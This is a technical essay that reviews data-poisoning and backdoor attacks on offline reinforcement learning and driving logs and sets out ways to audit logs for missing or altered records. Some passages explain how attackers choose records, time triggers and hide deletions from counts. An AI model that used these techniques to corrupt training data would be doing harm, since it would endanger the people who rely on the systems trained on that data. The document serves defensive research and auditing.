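The exponential growth seems to come from the method of proof. The total error is a sum of single-step errors, and Zhou and colleagues have a single-step bound with C in place of C^l. If the sequence starts from a pair drawn from the policy's occupancy, the pairs it reaches t steps later are at most 1/γ^t times as common as in the occupancy, and the discount γ^t cancels that factor. The total error is then at most l times the single-step bound. For the toy log, this replaces 1,024 with 20, which the deletion raises to about 40.

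One step in the argument also fails in general. To get from C to C^l, Zhou and colleagues assume that any limit on the ratio for state-action pairs also applies to the ratio of action probabilities. In a hypothetical log, half of the records show a car near the edge of its lane, and the driver steers back in a tenth of those. The target policy spends 5 per cent of its time near the edge and always steers back. Steering back near the edge then makes up 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the data and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 of the policy's visits, so the ratio for this pair is 1. The ratio of action probabilities is 1/0.1 = 10. If driver and policy behave identically in the middle of the lane, the coefficient for the whole log is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, well below 10.

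The sequence coefficient, like the single-step version, excludes anything missing from the data, so an attack that completely removes a rare sequence can lower the coefficient it is meant to raise. Zhou and colleagues consider sequence coverage infeasible to compute directly for continuous logs, and they report no value of the coefficient before or after an attack. Their experiments therefore show how returns changed, but not that coverage was the cause.

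### Why would a whole policy collapse?

Under attack, CQL kept a seventh of its return on Walker2D. This is strange for an attack on rare behaviour, because failures confined to rare situations should hardly change an average score, as the skid example showed.

Part of the answer could be that in Walker2D and Hopper, a single fall ends the run and forfeits all later reward. A clean run on Walker2D lasts up to 1,000 steps and earns about three points per step, so a return of 438 corresponds to a fall after roughly 140 steps. One per cent of the log is 10,000 steps, or 2,000 five-step sequences, which is one sequence for every 500 steps of the log. If the policy met these situations as often as they appear in the log and fell every time, it would last about 430 steps on average and lose 57 per cent of its return. To lose 86 per cent, it would have to fall three and a half times as often. That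 is possible if the policy's own errors keep unbalancing the robot, as the earlier argument about emptier regions suggests.

The Half-Cheetah result is harder to explain, because a stumble there does not end the run. An experiment by Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, gives an idea of how much repeated bad actions lower the return in this task. They planted a backdoor, a hidden habit that a policy shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input. When they showed the trigger at every tenth step, CQL's return on Half-Cheetah fell by 39 per cent, from 4,726 to 2,873. The rare-pattern attack reduced CQL's return on the same robot by 87 per cent without any trigger. Either the policy went wrong far more often than in a few rare situations, or it got the robot stuck in a position from which it could not recover.

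The theory concerns errors in value estimates, but behaviour cloning does not estimate values. Its performance still fell about as much as that of the other learners, although 99 per cent of its examples were untouched. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack works on any kind of learner. It could equally mean that the damage has little to do with the mechanism in the theory.

If the attack destroys rare behaviours, the altered policies should perform normally until they need one and then fail. A breakdown of the test runs might have shown whether this happened, but Zhou and colleagues report only average returns. Those averages show that changing rare records caused a broad loss of ability, which any developer would notice in the first tests. The experiment does not show that an adversary could produce a policy that fails only in rare situations, such as a car that passes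 its tests but crashes on ice.

### Beside random damage at higher rates

Other researchers have corrupted much larger shares of the same kinds of log at random, and most of the resulting policies scored nearly as well as before. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) flipped the sign of 30 per cent of the rewards in six logs. Five of the six policies lost less than 6 per cent of their scores. For example, CQL's average score on Walker2D over five seeds fell from 81.8 to 77.4, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The exception was CQL on a Hopper log of a learner's practice runs, where the score fell from 85.2 to 25.1.

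Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, planted a backdoor by replacing a random 10 per cent of the records with ones that had altered states, bad actions and high rewards. When the trigger did not appear, the average return over nine learners fell by 9.6 per cent on Hopper, 0.3 per cent on Half-Cheetah, 3.0 per cent on Walker2D and 0.7 per cent in CARLA.

| Change to a Walker2D log | Share of records | Loss of return or score |
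|---|---|---|
| Rare patterns altered, CQL (Zhou and colleagues) | 1% | 86% |
| Random records replaced, trigger hidden, nine learners (Gong and colleagues) | 10% | 3% |
| Rewards inverted at random, CQL (Xu and colleagues) | 30% | 5% |
| All rewards inverted, CQL (Xu and colleagues) | 100% | 17% |

The rows of the table do not measure quite the same thing. A learner that stays close to recorded actions can do tolerably well despite false rewards, because the recorded driving or walking was already competent. In the backdoor experiment, the trigger marks the false records, so a learner can treat them as a separate case that doesn't affect ordinary behaviour. A learner has neither protection against small, unmarked shifts in states and actions. A fair comparison would apply the same shifts to randomly chosen sequences, but Zhou and colleagues give no figures for that. Even so, the gap in the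 table is so wide that rarity would need to have an unusually strong effect to account for it.

Zhou and colleagues claim that altering 1 per cent of a log with their attack is as effective as altering 10 per cent with the older attack by Gong and colleagues. But the losses they quote for the older attack occur only while the trigger is showing. They also define their measure of loss by the return in "the trigger environment", although their attack has no trigger. This is probably left over from the literature on backdoors.

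There may also be a problem with the Hopper log. Zhou and colleagues describe all their MuJoCo logs as medium-level, but on Hopper their cloner scores 3,450 from clean data, and a cloner can rarely do much better than the policy it copies. Zhao and colleagues put the normal return of CQL on the medium Hopper log at about 2,000, while Gong and colleagues got 3,544 from a cloner on a log that mixes medium and expert runs. The clean returns that Zhou and colleagues report look more like those from the mixed log. If they used that log, the rare patterns could be quite different from those in a medium one.

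Results in this field can change substantially when another team repeats the experiment. Zhao and colleagues reran the attack of Gong and colleagues on Half-Cheetah with CQL and the same 10 per cent budget. With the trigger at every tenth step, the two teams reported similar returns of 2,944 and 3,048. With the trigger showing for 20 steps in a row, Gong and colleagues had reported that the return fell by almost two-thirds, from 4,700 to 1,710, but in the rerun it fell by only about 3 per cent, from 4,695 to 4,576.

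### Other ways to choose the records

Some attacks with a small budget do nearly the opposite of targeting rare behaviours and focus on behaviour the log covers well. The policy contrast attack by Xu and colleagues exploits the fact that a cautious offline learner picks the best policy among those the log covers well. It tries to make the good policies in that group look bad and the bad ones look good. To do this, it learns good policies and a bad one from the log, then lowers the rewards for actions close to those of the good policies and raises them for actions close to those of the bad one.

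The policy contrast attack cut the sum of the six scores by 32 per cent. Random inversion of 30 per cent of the rewards, which made the same total change in rewards, cut it by 15 per cent. The attack's advantage varied a lot between logs, and even among attacks on rewards, no single selection rule was best everywhere. On a Walker2D log of practice runs, the policy contrast attack cut the score from 80.2 to 31.9, while random inversion cut it only to 78.7. On the Hopper log where random inversion had ruined the score, the policy contrast attack did slightly less harm. On one Half-Cheetah log, it cut the score from 44.3 to 37.8, while a simpler method that promoted a randomly chosen policy cut it to 1.7.

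Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, instead attack the world model, a network that some agents use to plan by predicting what will happen after each action. The attacker first works out a false world model that would lead the agent to plan badly, then alters the recorded outcomes that disagree most with it, however common those steps are. Hu and colleagues report large drops in performance on several robot control benchmarks, but in their main experiments the attacker knows the victim's network and its starting weights. Zhou and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who needs only the log and the ability to train a policy on it.

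Zhao and colleagues propose the most direct alternative to choosing records by rarity. They choose records by temporal-difference error, the gap between the value a network assigns to a step and the value implied by the reward and the next state. Steps with a large gap strongly affect the learner's estimates. They call selection by frequency counts inherently inefficient because it ignores how much each record contributes to learning. However, they were criticising an older backdoor attack called BadRL, and they tested their rule only against random choice.

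The table shows CQL's return on Walker2D when the attacker alters 5 per cent of the log and later shows the trigger. Without the trigger, the return is 3,485 when the attacker alters randomly chosen records and 3,430 when the attacker alters those with the largest errors.

| When the trigger appears | Records chosen at random | Records with the largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10th step | 2,972 | 452 |
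| Every 20th step | 3,290 | 3,166 |
| Every 50th step | 3,358 | 3,176 |
| 5 steps in a row | 2,719 | 1,973 |
| 20 steps in a row | 1,803 | 1,791 |

The difference is very large in the first row and almost zero in the last. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the first row, along with a similar result on Hopper, where the return was 33 instead of 1,031. They also tested the records just below the top 5 per cent. These did less damage than the top 5 per cent when the trigger appeared at every tenth step, leaving a return of 1,580, but more when it appeared for 20 steps in a row, leaving 1,485. The size of the error therefore helps identify which records matter, but does not rank them reliably.

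The two rules may also overlap, because a network has few examples from which to learn the value of a rare situation and so often makes large errors there. A test with the same log, budget and type of alteration would show whether considering rarity helps an attacker who already knows the errors. Zhao and colleagues did not include rarity in their comparison, and Zhou and colleagues did not include temporal-difference error in theirs.

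Attacks can also succeed by tampering with a common behaviour. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, used a racing game in which the accelerator is pressed in nearly half of all recorded frames. They put a small red square in the corner of 5 per cent of those frames, or 2.31 per cent of the log, and changed none of the recorded actions. The cloner learned to associate the square with accelerating. Over ten seeds, it accelerated on 96 per cent of the frames with a square, compared with 31 per cent for a policy trained on a clean log. Its average score without the square was 839, almost the same as the clean policy's 841.

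Backdoors still depend on sparse data. Before the attack, the log contains no frames with a red square, so the attacker supplies every record that has one. The local contamination rate is therefore 100 per cent, with no genuine records to counteract the poisoned ones. An attacker who can control what the policy sees later doesn't need to search the log for a rare situation, because creating one is easier.

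Zhao and colleagues found some direct evidence that an unusual trigger works better. Their trigger sets one reading to a high but possible value and leaves related readings unchanged, a combination that seldom occurs in the log. When they built the trigger from typical values instead, CQL's return on Hopper with no trigger present fell to 978, compared with 1,941 for the unusual combination. They think the policy confused ordinary states with triggered ones. On Walker2D, with the trigger present at every tenth step, the return was 2,741 for typical values and 452 for unusual ones.

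Critical moments also matter after training. Kalra and colleagues allowed an attacker to show the red square 100 times while the policy was driving. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. The average fell to about −4,700, with a standard error of nearly 1,200, when the attacker saved the square for moments when the policy was nearly certain that some action other than accelerating was right, as in a sharp bend. Accelerating was common in the log and harmless on most of the track, but it did damage at the few moments when the car needed to do something else.

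## Counting behaviours and checking for missing ones

Anyone who receives a driving log can check it for missing records by counting the behaviours it contains. The auditor chooses a unit to count, groups similar units, merges repeats, counts each group and compares the results with expected counts. The check works best against deletion, which lowers counts directly. It requires no model training, so an auditor can run it before deciding whether to use the log.

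### What to count

The smallest unit to count is the state-action pair at a single time step. The concentrability coefficient is defined over these pairs, and software can count them without having to identify manoeuvres. But this count ignores the order of the steps and makes a few events look like many. A three-second skid recovery supplies 30 steps, which are far from independent examples.

In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) audited part of nuPlan, a public driving dataset. They took a snapshot every half second, described it as a network of lanes, vehicles and crossings, and searched it for nine patterns. In the Boston data, 50,826 snapshots showed the car on a straight road and 50 showed it on a roundabout. Those 50 snapshots cover 25 seconds of driving and may come from only a few trips. An auditor who wants to know how many roundabout examples a policy could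 learn from should count separate passes instead of snapshots.

Short sequences preserve order, but eight groups of steps give 32,768 possible sequences of five, most of which will be rare or absent in any log. Zhou and colleagues found that merging repeats, as the rare-pattern attack does, cut the number of distinct patterns on Walker2D by nearly 80 per cent. But merged patterns no longer show how long anything lasted, so if an adversary deletes every skid longer than two seconds and leaves the short ones, no pattern disappears.

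A named manoeuvre, such as recovering from a skid, is the easiest unit to compare with outside information, because test engineers and accident investigators use similar names. Counting manoeuvres requires a rule that software can apply. For example, software might record a skid whenever the car rotates much faster than expected from its speed and steering angle, and a recovery when the rotation returns to the expected rate.

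Any such rule will miss some skids, and a second, independent method can show roughly how many. Suppose the rule finds 80 skids, people watching the video find 75, and 60 appear on both lists. The people found three-quarters of the skids on the rule's list. If they also found three-quarters of all the skids, the log contains about 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate will be too low if both methods miss gentle skids, and it covers only the skids still in the log.

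### Groups that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose an auditor counts skid recoveries together with all other sharp steering corrections and expects 5,000 in the log. Deleting 50 recoveries lowers the count to 4,950. A count of that size varies by chance by about 70 from one log to another, so the auditor would not notice the deletion.

Now suppose the auditor splits the 100 expected recoveries into 50 groups by speed, road surface and direction, with two expected in each. About seven of the groups will be empty by chance even in a clean log. If an adversary deletes half of the recoveries at random, about 18 will be empty, but no single empty group shows that anything was deleted. The loss becomes obvious only when the auditor adds the groups together. It therefore makes sense to count at several levels of detail.

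Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, measured how much more data finer categories require. They trained a network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes from German motorways into categories. They estimated how many scenes a dataset needs for 95 per cent certainty that it contains every category, including a hypothetical new one that makes up one scene in a thousand.

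| Categories | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

By this standard, Roßberg and colleagues' data were complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. The difference probably comes from categories with a single example. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing something that occurs once in 9,841 scenes, one needs about three times that many scenes, or 29,500. The researchers ran far fewer simulations than their method called for and describe the figures as approximations. They also warn that using too few categories would group dissimilar scenes together, and they have no reliable way to find the best number.

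The choice of features matters as much as the number of groups. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, points out that clusters can represent driving well only if the features used to form them are complete. If the features leave out the road surface, braking on ice and braking on dry asphalt can end up in the same group. A network may learn features that separate them, but a person will find it harder to say what each group contains.

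An auditor who counts behaviours only by category can miss a gap within a category, even when the category is sensible. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, compared simulated traffic from CARLA with real traffic from Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded in six American cities. Both contained scenes with a vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, but in the simulated scenes the neighbouring vehicle hardly ever drove at 12 to 15 metres per second, a common range in the real data.

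### Something to compare the count with

An auditor can tell from a count that examples are missing only by knowing, from another source, how many the log should contain. Fifty skid recoveries in a driving log could be all that the drivers recorded in a mild winter or half of what they recorded in a harsh one.

The best reference is an earlier version of the same log, because the auditor can compare the two exactly, record by record. Even one missing recovery then needs an explanation other than chance. Collection logs can be almost as good. A carmaker may hold a separate list of the times when each car's stability control intervened, and the auditor can look up those moments in the dataset. If an adversary has deleted 50 of 100 recoveries, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all still there is about one in 1,700. This spot check needs no expected count, and it works for behaviours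 that occurred only a few times.

A second dataset from similar roads gives a weaker reference, because the two may differ for innocent reasons. Mühlenstädt and Bause looked for 18 typical traffic situations in a real dataset and a simulated one. One situation, in which a vehicle pulls out of its lane at an intersection, appeared in 8.2 per cent of the real scenes and 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones. At the real rate, the 2,050 simulated scenes would have contained 168 examples, but they contained about six. The shortfall arose because the simulator generated its traffic more or less at random and seldom produced that situation, not because anyone had deleted examples.

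Safety engineers also work with lists of required situations. They start from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic for which a system is built. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as how fully a dataset contains the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in that domain. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) recommends drawing up the list before recording anything, checking existing datasets against it, and planning drives to fill the gaps. Accident databases can provide entries that ordinary driving would not.

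de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, turn such a list into a percentage. They cross scenario categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, with tags, such as another vehicle on the left, and calculate

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n \times \text{tags} \times \text{categories}} \sum \min(n, \text{count})$$

where the sum runs over every combination of tag and category and n is the number of examples required of each. On motorway data with ten categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100 per cent for n = 10. The formula suits its purpose, which is to find combinations with too few examples. For detecting deletion it has a serious weakness, because it ignores everything above n. If n is 10, an adversary can delete 90 of 100 recoveries without changing the result.

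Lists of required situations seldom include how often each one should occur. An auditor can therefore use a list to notice that snow is missing altogether, but will need another source to notice that half the examples of snow are missing. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that included practitioners' views, defining coverage targets remains a key difficulty. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported no established method for deciding when a collection of scenarios is sufficient.

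### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single steering angle in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash under a modern standard. Hashes of individual files don't reveal a deletion, because the remaining files still match. To detect deletions, the auditor needs a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. The data collector signs the manifest with a private key, so an adversary without the key can't sign a shortened list.

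If every file matches a properly signed manifest, the auditor knows that nobody has changed, added or removed a file since the signing, unless someone stole the key. This check detects tampering after collection, one of the two cases that Liu and colleagues distinguish, but only if the files were signed before the tampering. It can't detect tampering during collection. The signatures will still be valid if a crew switches off the recorder on icy mornings, or if a provider deletes 50 recoveries the evening before signing.

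A recorder in the car can sign each trip as it ends, which leaves less time to tamper with the data before it is signed. It can also number each trip and include the hash of the previous one, so that removing a trip from the middle breaks the chain. Removing the most recent trips leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so someone outside the firm should hold the latest hash or the total number of trips. These checks don't show that the driver behaved normally or that the sensors worked.

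Ordinary processing, such as converting units or resampling a log, also changes a file's hash, so the file no longer matches the original manifest. A provenance record can link the processed files to the originals by listing the input hashes, software version, settings and output hashes for each step. An auditor with the signed originals can then repeat the step and compare the results, if the software gives the same output every time.

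*TUCO* (2026) describes three families of methods for curating robot data. Some score the quality of demonstrations, some use a policy's results, and some promote diversity, for example by removing redundant trajectories. A filter based on any of them might remove half of the skid recoveries while working as configured, and the provenance record would still be accurate. Counting each behaviour before and after every filter would show the loss.

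### How large a shortfall is too large?

Without an exact reference, the auditor has to decide whether a low count could be due to chance. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. If the auditor expects 100 skid recoveries, the standard deviation is 10, so a count of 50 is five standard deviations below expectation. The probability of a count that low or lower is about one in 40 million.

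This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 100 is a count from an earlier log of the same size, it varies by chance too, and the gap shrinks to about four standard deviations. Clustering makes a much bigger difference. Suppose skids happen only on icy days, with ten skids on each, and the auditor expects ten icy days. A count of 50 then means five icy days, and the probability of five or fewer is about 7 per cent. An auditor should therefore count icy days as well as skids, or look at weather records for the period.

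Rare behaviours can be missing from a log by chance. If the auditor expects four examples of a behaviour, the probability of finding none is e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent. Among 200 such behaviours, about 3.7 will be missing from a clean log on average. Eight or more will be missing about 3 per cent of the time, so an auditor might treat eight as suspicious. An adversary could eliminate four of these behaviours by removing about 16 records, and the total number missing would still be below eight about half of the time. Even if the total did reach eight, the auditor would not know which four the adversary had eliminated.

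The table shows how much an adversary has to delete before a count looks suspiciously low. The figures are for an auditor who checks 200 behaviours and accepts a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, which allows a false-alarm rate of 0.025 per cent for each behaviour.

| Expected count | Highest count that raises an alarm | Loss at that count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | – |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
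| 25 | 9 | 64% |
| 100 | 66 | 34% |
| 1,000 | About 890 | 11% |

If 100 recoveries are expected, an adversary who deletes 30 will go undetected more than half the time. An adversary can delete every record without being detected when fewer than about eight are expected. Counting is therefore least sensitive for the rarest behaviours, which take the fewest deletions to remove.

### Behaviours that appear only once

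Counts can also suggest how much is missing from a log without any list of what should be there. The missing mass, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) defines it, is the total probability of everything that does not occur in a sample. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while working on the Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate is

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

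where n is the number of records and N₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 manoeuvres, 120 of which are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next manoeuvre will be of a kind not in the log, called the missing mass, is then about 1.2 per cent (120/10,000). If an adversary deletes those 120 records, no kind appears only once, so the estimate falls to zero even though the log now covers fewer kinds than before. The total probability of the deleted kinds is estimated by 2N₂/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds that appeared twice in the original log and n is the number of manoeuvres in it. If N₂ was 70, the deleted kinds account for about 1.4 per cent of future driving, and the true missing mass has risen to about 2.6 per cent.

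A log with 70 kinds that appear twice and none that appear once would look odd to anyone who plotted the counts. The adversary can hide this by also deleting one record of each pair. That leaves 70 new kinds with a single record, and the estimate becomes 0.7 per cent, which is believable and better than the original 1.2. In total, the adversary deletes 190 records, or 1.9 per cent of the log. Changing the unique records to resemble common ones would have much the same effect without shortening the log.

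The estimate has limits even when nobody has tampered with the data. It assumes that future driving resembles the log, so if a firm recorded only in summer, the estimate won't account for snow. It also depends on how the records are grouped, because finer groups produce more kinds with only one record. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most results in this field concern the total probability of all unseen events, not the probability of any particular one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to deployed systems by setting a minimum number of records for each kind of situation. This is closer to what an auditor of policies needs, because a policy can seldom learn enough from one recorded skid.

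### What counting cannot find

An auditor who counts named manoeuvres will not notice if an unnamed one disappears. The records that match no category give some idea of how much the list leaves out. In nuPlan, Braat and colleagues found 1,618 such snapshots from Boston and 5,457 from Singapore, about 2 and 3 per cent of the total. One showed a car that seemed to be in a car park. In the motorway data, de Gelder and colleagues found that about a quarter of all moments fitted none of their ten categories. They could raise coverage to 100 per cent by adding a category for cars with no vehicle ahead, but a category that broad could lose many unusual events before its count looked wrong. Examining a sample of the leftover moments and naming what they contain is more useful.

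Distortion can leave the counts unchanged. If an adversary replaces countersteering with hard braking in 50 of the 100 skid recoveries, a rule that recognises skids by the car's rotation still finds 100 skids. The auditor could catch this by counting what drivers did in each skid, if someone knows what they should have done. The rare-pattern attack lowers the count of a rare pattern, but the few records it adds to a common one make no visible difference. The attacker aims at one grouping, so counting with several other groupings, and keeping them private, should make the attack harder to hide.

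Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested how well automatic quality scores find wrong actions of this kind. In a simple simulation, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. In 40 per cent of the demonstrations, the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object. A behaviour cloner trained on the mixed data succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for one trained on clean data. Scoring demonstrations by length was no better than guessing, because the faulty ones were as long as the others. None of the five scores that ignored the robot's states helped, and some ranked the faulty demonstrations above the clean ones. The best score that included the states raised success to 48 per cent. Bedi used only three random seeds and deliberately chose a fault that shows in the states, so the result is a reason for caution about action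 statistics but little evidence of how often they miss real faults.

A demonstration can also show sound behaviour but have the wrong label. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, studied this problem in robots that learn to follow written instructions. If a demonstration of closing an oven is labelled "open the oven", it passes the usual quality checks, and anyone counting labels will count it as the wrong behaviour. Their method compares each demonstration with its 30 nearest neighbours and with the average demonstration of every task, using each camera and the robot's joint readings separately. It gives more weight to the sources that point clearly to one task. In a test on nearly 3,000 real demonstrations, 30 per cent of them mislabelled, the method ranked mismatches above correct labels almost perfectly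 and proposed the right label for 98 per cent of the mismatches it caught.

The method assumes a fixed list of tasks with several demonstrations of each, and it would probably do worse on rare tasks. If a task has ten demonstrations, at most nine of the 30 neighbours of any one of them can come from the same task, so neighbours from other tasks may outweigh them even when the task's labels are correct. If half of the ten labels are false, the average for that task is also wrong.

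Finally, a policy can succeed even when the count is low. Braat and colleagues scored Boston scenes by how often similar ones occurred in the Singapore data, with a deduction for complexity, and compared the scores with the errors of a planner trained in Singapore. The planner tended to make smaller errors in scenes with higher scores, but the correlations were only about −0.1, so the scores explained roughly 1 per cent of the variation in errors. In one scene with a low score, the planner correctly predicted that the car would stay stopped behind a stationary vehicle.

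## Measuring how much a policy depends on a few records

A low count shows only that a behaviour may be vulnerable. To find out whether it is, an auditor can remove the examples, retrain the policy and test it in the situations those examples covered. This measures dependence, one of the three factors in the estimate of harm.

### The removal test

For the driving log of 10,000 trajectories, the test could run as follows:

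1. Choose the group to remove (here the 100 trajectories with a skid recovery) and fix a set of test situations, such as 200 simulated skids at various speeds and on various surfaces.
2. Train five policies on the full log, each with a different random seed.
3. Remove the 100 recoveries and train five more policies with the same seeds.
4. Restore the recoveries, remove 100 trajectories at random and train another five, with a fresh random draw for each.
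5. Run all 15 policies in the same 200 skids and count the failures.

The policies from steps 3 and 4 all learn from 9,900 trajectories, so any difference between them must come from which records are missing or from chance. The table shows invented results for an average policy of each kind. In this example, ordinary driving leads to a skid in one run in 100, and only skids cause crashes.

| Training data | Failures in 200 test skids | Expected crashes in 200 ordinary runs |
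|---|---|---|
| Full log | 20 | 0.2 |
| 100 random trajectories removed | 20 | 0.2 |
| 100 recoveries removed | 120 | 1.2 |

The damage is obvious in the skids but hard to see in ordinary runs. The damaged policy would have about a 30 per cent chance of completing all 200 ordinary runs without a crash. A good chance of seeing the difference would require more than 2,000 ordinary runs of each policy, and the average return would hardly change.

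Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found a similar pattern when they repeated an earlier experiment on offline reinforcement learning. They sorted recorded trajectories into clusters, removed one cluster at a time and retrained with five seeds. In a small grid game, the learner's estimate of its reward from the start of the game was 0.307 with all the data. Removing one of the ten clusters lowered the estimate by 1 per cent, to 0.304, but changed the chosen action in 14 per cent of cases. In the video game Seaquest, removing one cluster lowered the estimate from 3.57 to 2.01, while removing another lowered it only to 3.54.

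These comparisons are with the full dataset, so part of a drop could come from having less data. The measure is also the learner's own estimate of its performance, not a tested score, and missing records can make that estimate inaccurate. In another game, Q\*Bert, leaving out one cluster raised the estimate.

The removal test can show little change either because the policy learned to handle skids from other records or because it never learned to handle them at all. A policy that already fails in 190 of the 200 skids can't get much worse, so the auditor should first check how the policy performs when trained on the full log. If removing the recoveries makes the policy better, some of them probably teach the wrong action.

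### Controls

Training the same policy twice can give very different results. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, trained a simulated delivery robot on 200 demonstrations, and its success rate ranged from 52 to 100 per cent depending on the random seed. An auditor who trained one policy with the recoveries and one without could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of removing them.

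Five seeds are enough to detect a large effect. If chance alone were at work, all five policies trained without recoveries would do worse than all five trained after random removals 1 time in 252. Training several policies of each kind is much more efficient than comparing one policy with many. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, compared one with many because they wanted to know whether an edited policy could be distinguished from policies retrained without 30 of 130 demonstrations. They needed 19 retrained policies to bring the lowest possible p-value down to 1 in 20.

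The auditor should measure this random variation in the test situations. Li and colleagues compared the actions of independently retrained policies and found that they typically differed by 1.8 units around the point where the removed demonstrations departed from the others, but by 7.3 units near the end of the task. Judged by the figure for all regions together, which was 3.8, their best edited policy would have passed for a retrained one, although it clearly differed around the point of departure, which was the region that mattered.

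Comparing actions takes less work than running the policy, but it can be a misleading measure of how well the policy performs. The same edited policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a real robot, against 20 of 20 for a retrained policy, even though the edit had closed only a quarter of the gap in actions. Conversely, a small gap could cause a failure if it occurs at a critical moment.

All the policies also need the same training procedure. Pathak and Krishna studied a robot that several users corrected in turn, and tried to recover the robot that would have existed without one of those users. Retraining in one pass on the other users' corrections missed this target by 1.3 times the variation between seeds. Retraining on the remaining sessions in their original order came as close as that variation allowed. The one-pass method missed by just as much in a control where no user's corrections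 depended on another's, so the training order caused the error. An auditor should therefore retrain the full-log policy too, instead of comparing the new policies with one trained earlier by a different procedure.

Removing records from the training data means deleting every copy of them. In one of Pathak and Krishna's experiments, a departed user's habit faded to 15 per cent of its original strength under further training and then stayed there, because the user's corrections were still in a store that training reused. Deleting them reduced the habit to 2 per cent. Copies of a skid can also survive in augmented data or in a network pretrained on the log.

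The comparison also depends on what counts as one record. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute decisions to segments of behaviour because one long trajectory may contain several behaviours. Removing a one-minute run to exclude a three-second recovery also removes 57 seconds of other driving, so the random removals should also be of whole runs. If all the skids happened on icy days, a further control should remove icy runs without skids, to separate the effect of losing recoveries from the effect of losing icy driving.

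Removing the recoveries in stages, for example 25, 50, 75 and then all 100, helps because a policy's performance may not drop until the number left falls below some minimum. In *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026), a policy for passing a cube between two robot arms succeeded at most 30 per cent of the time with 15 or fewer demonstrations. The number of demonstrations mattered more than which ones the researchers chose. Spreading them over the cube's starting positions beat random choice only at 20 demonstrations, by 16 percentage points, and did worse than random choice at five because it picked extreme positions first. In a task like that, an adversary would gain little from choosing individual demonstrations carefully unless the total was already near the minimum.

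### Influence and memorisation

The removal test requires a group to remove, but an auditor may not know about every weak point, such as the single recovery on ice with a trailer. Testing each trajectory separately would take 50,000 training runs at five per trajectory. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, faced the same problem with image classifiers when they tested the long-tail theory. They define the influence of a training example i on a test case z as

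$$\text{infl}(i,z) = \Pr[\text{correct on } z \mid S] - \Pr[\text{correct on } z \mid S \text{ without } i]$$

where S is the training set and the probabilities reflect the randomness of training. Memorisation is the influence of an example on itself:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \text{infl}(i,i)$$

An image has a memorisation score of 1 if models always label it correctly after training on it and never do when it is left out of training. For a driving policy, getting through one particular test skid could count as correct.

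Estimating these values directly, to within about 0.1 for 50,000 images, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang needed far fewer runs because they trained each model on a random 70 per cent of the images and used the same models to estimate every image's influence. With 2,000 models, each image is in the training data of about 1,400 and missing from about 600. The difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates the image's influence, with a standard error of at most about 0.024.

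The method still takes a lot of computation. The reported training times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, add up to roughly 800,000 GPU-hours. A shortcut tested on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, trains a network once on all the images and then retrains only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 strongly memorised images, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The other layers had already learned from every image, including those left out of the subset. An auditor who retrains only the last layer of a driving policy would miss most of the dependence for the same reason.

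About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The researchers then looked for memorised training images that each raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found at least one for 1,462 test images, and exactly one for 1,298 of these.

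Feldman and Zhang removed every CIFAR-100 training image that belonged to a strongly linked pair. Their experiment shows how the overall gap can be small even though individual links are strong.

| Test images | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 strongly influenced ones | 72.1% | 45.4% |

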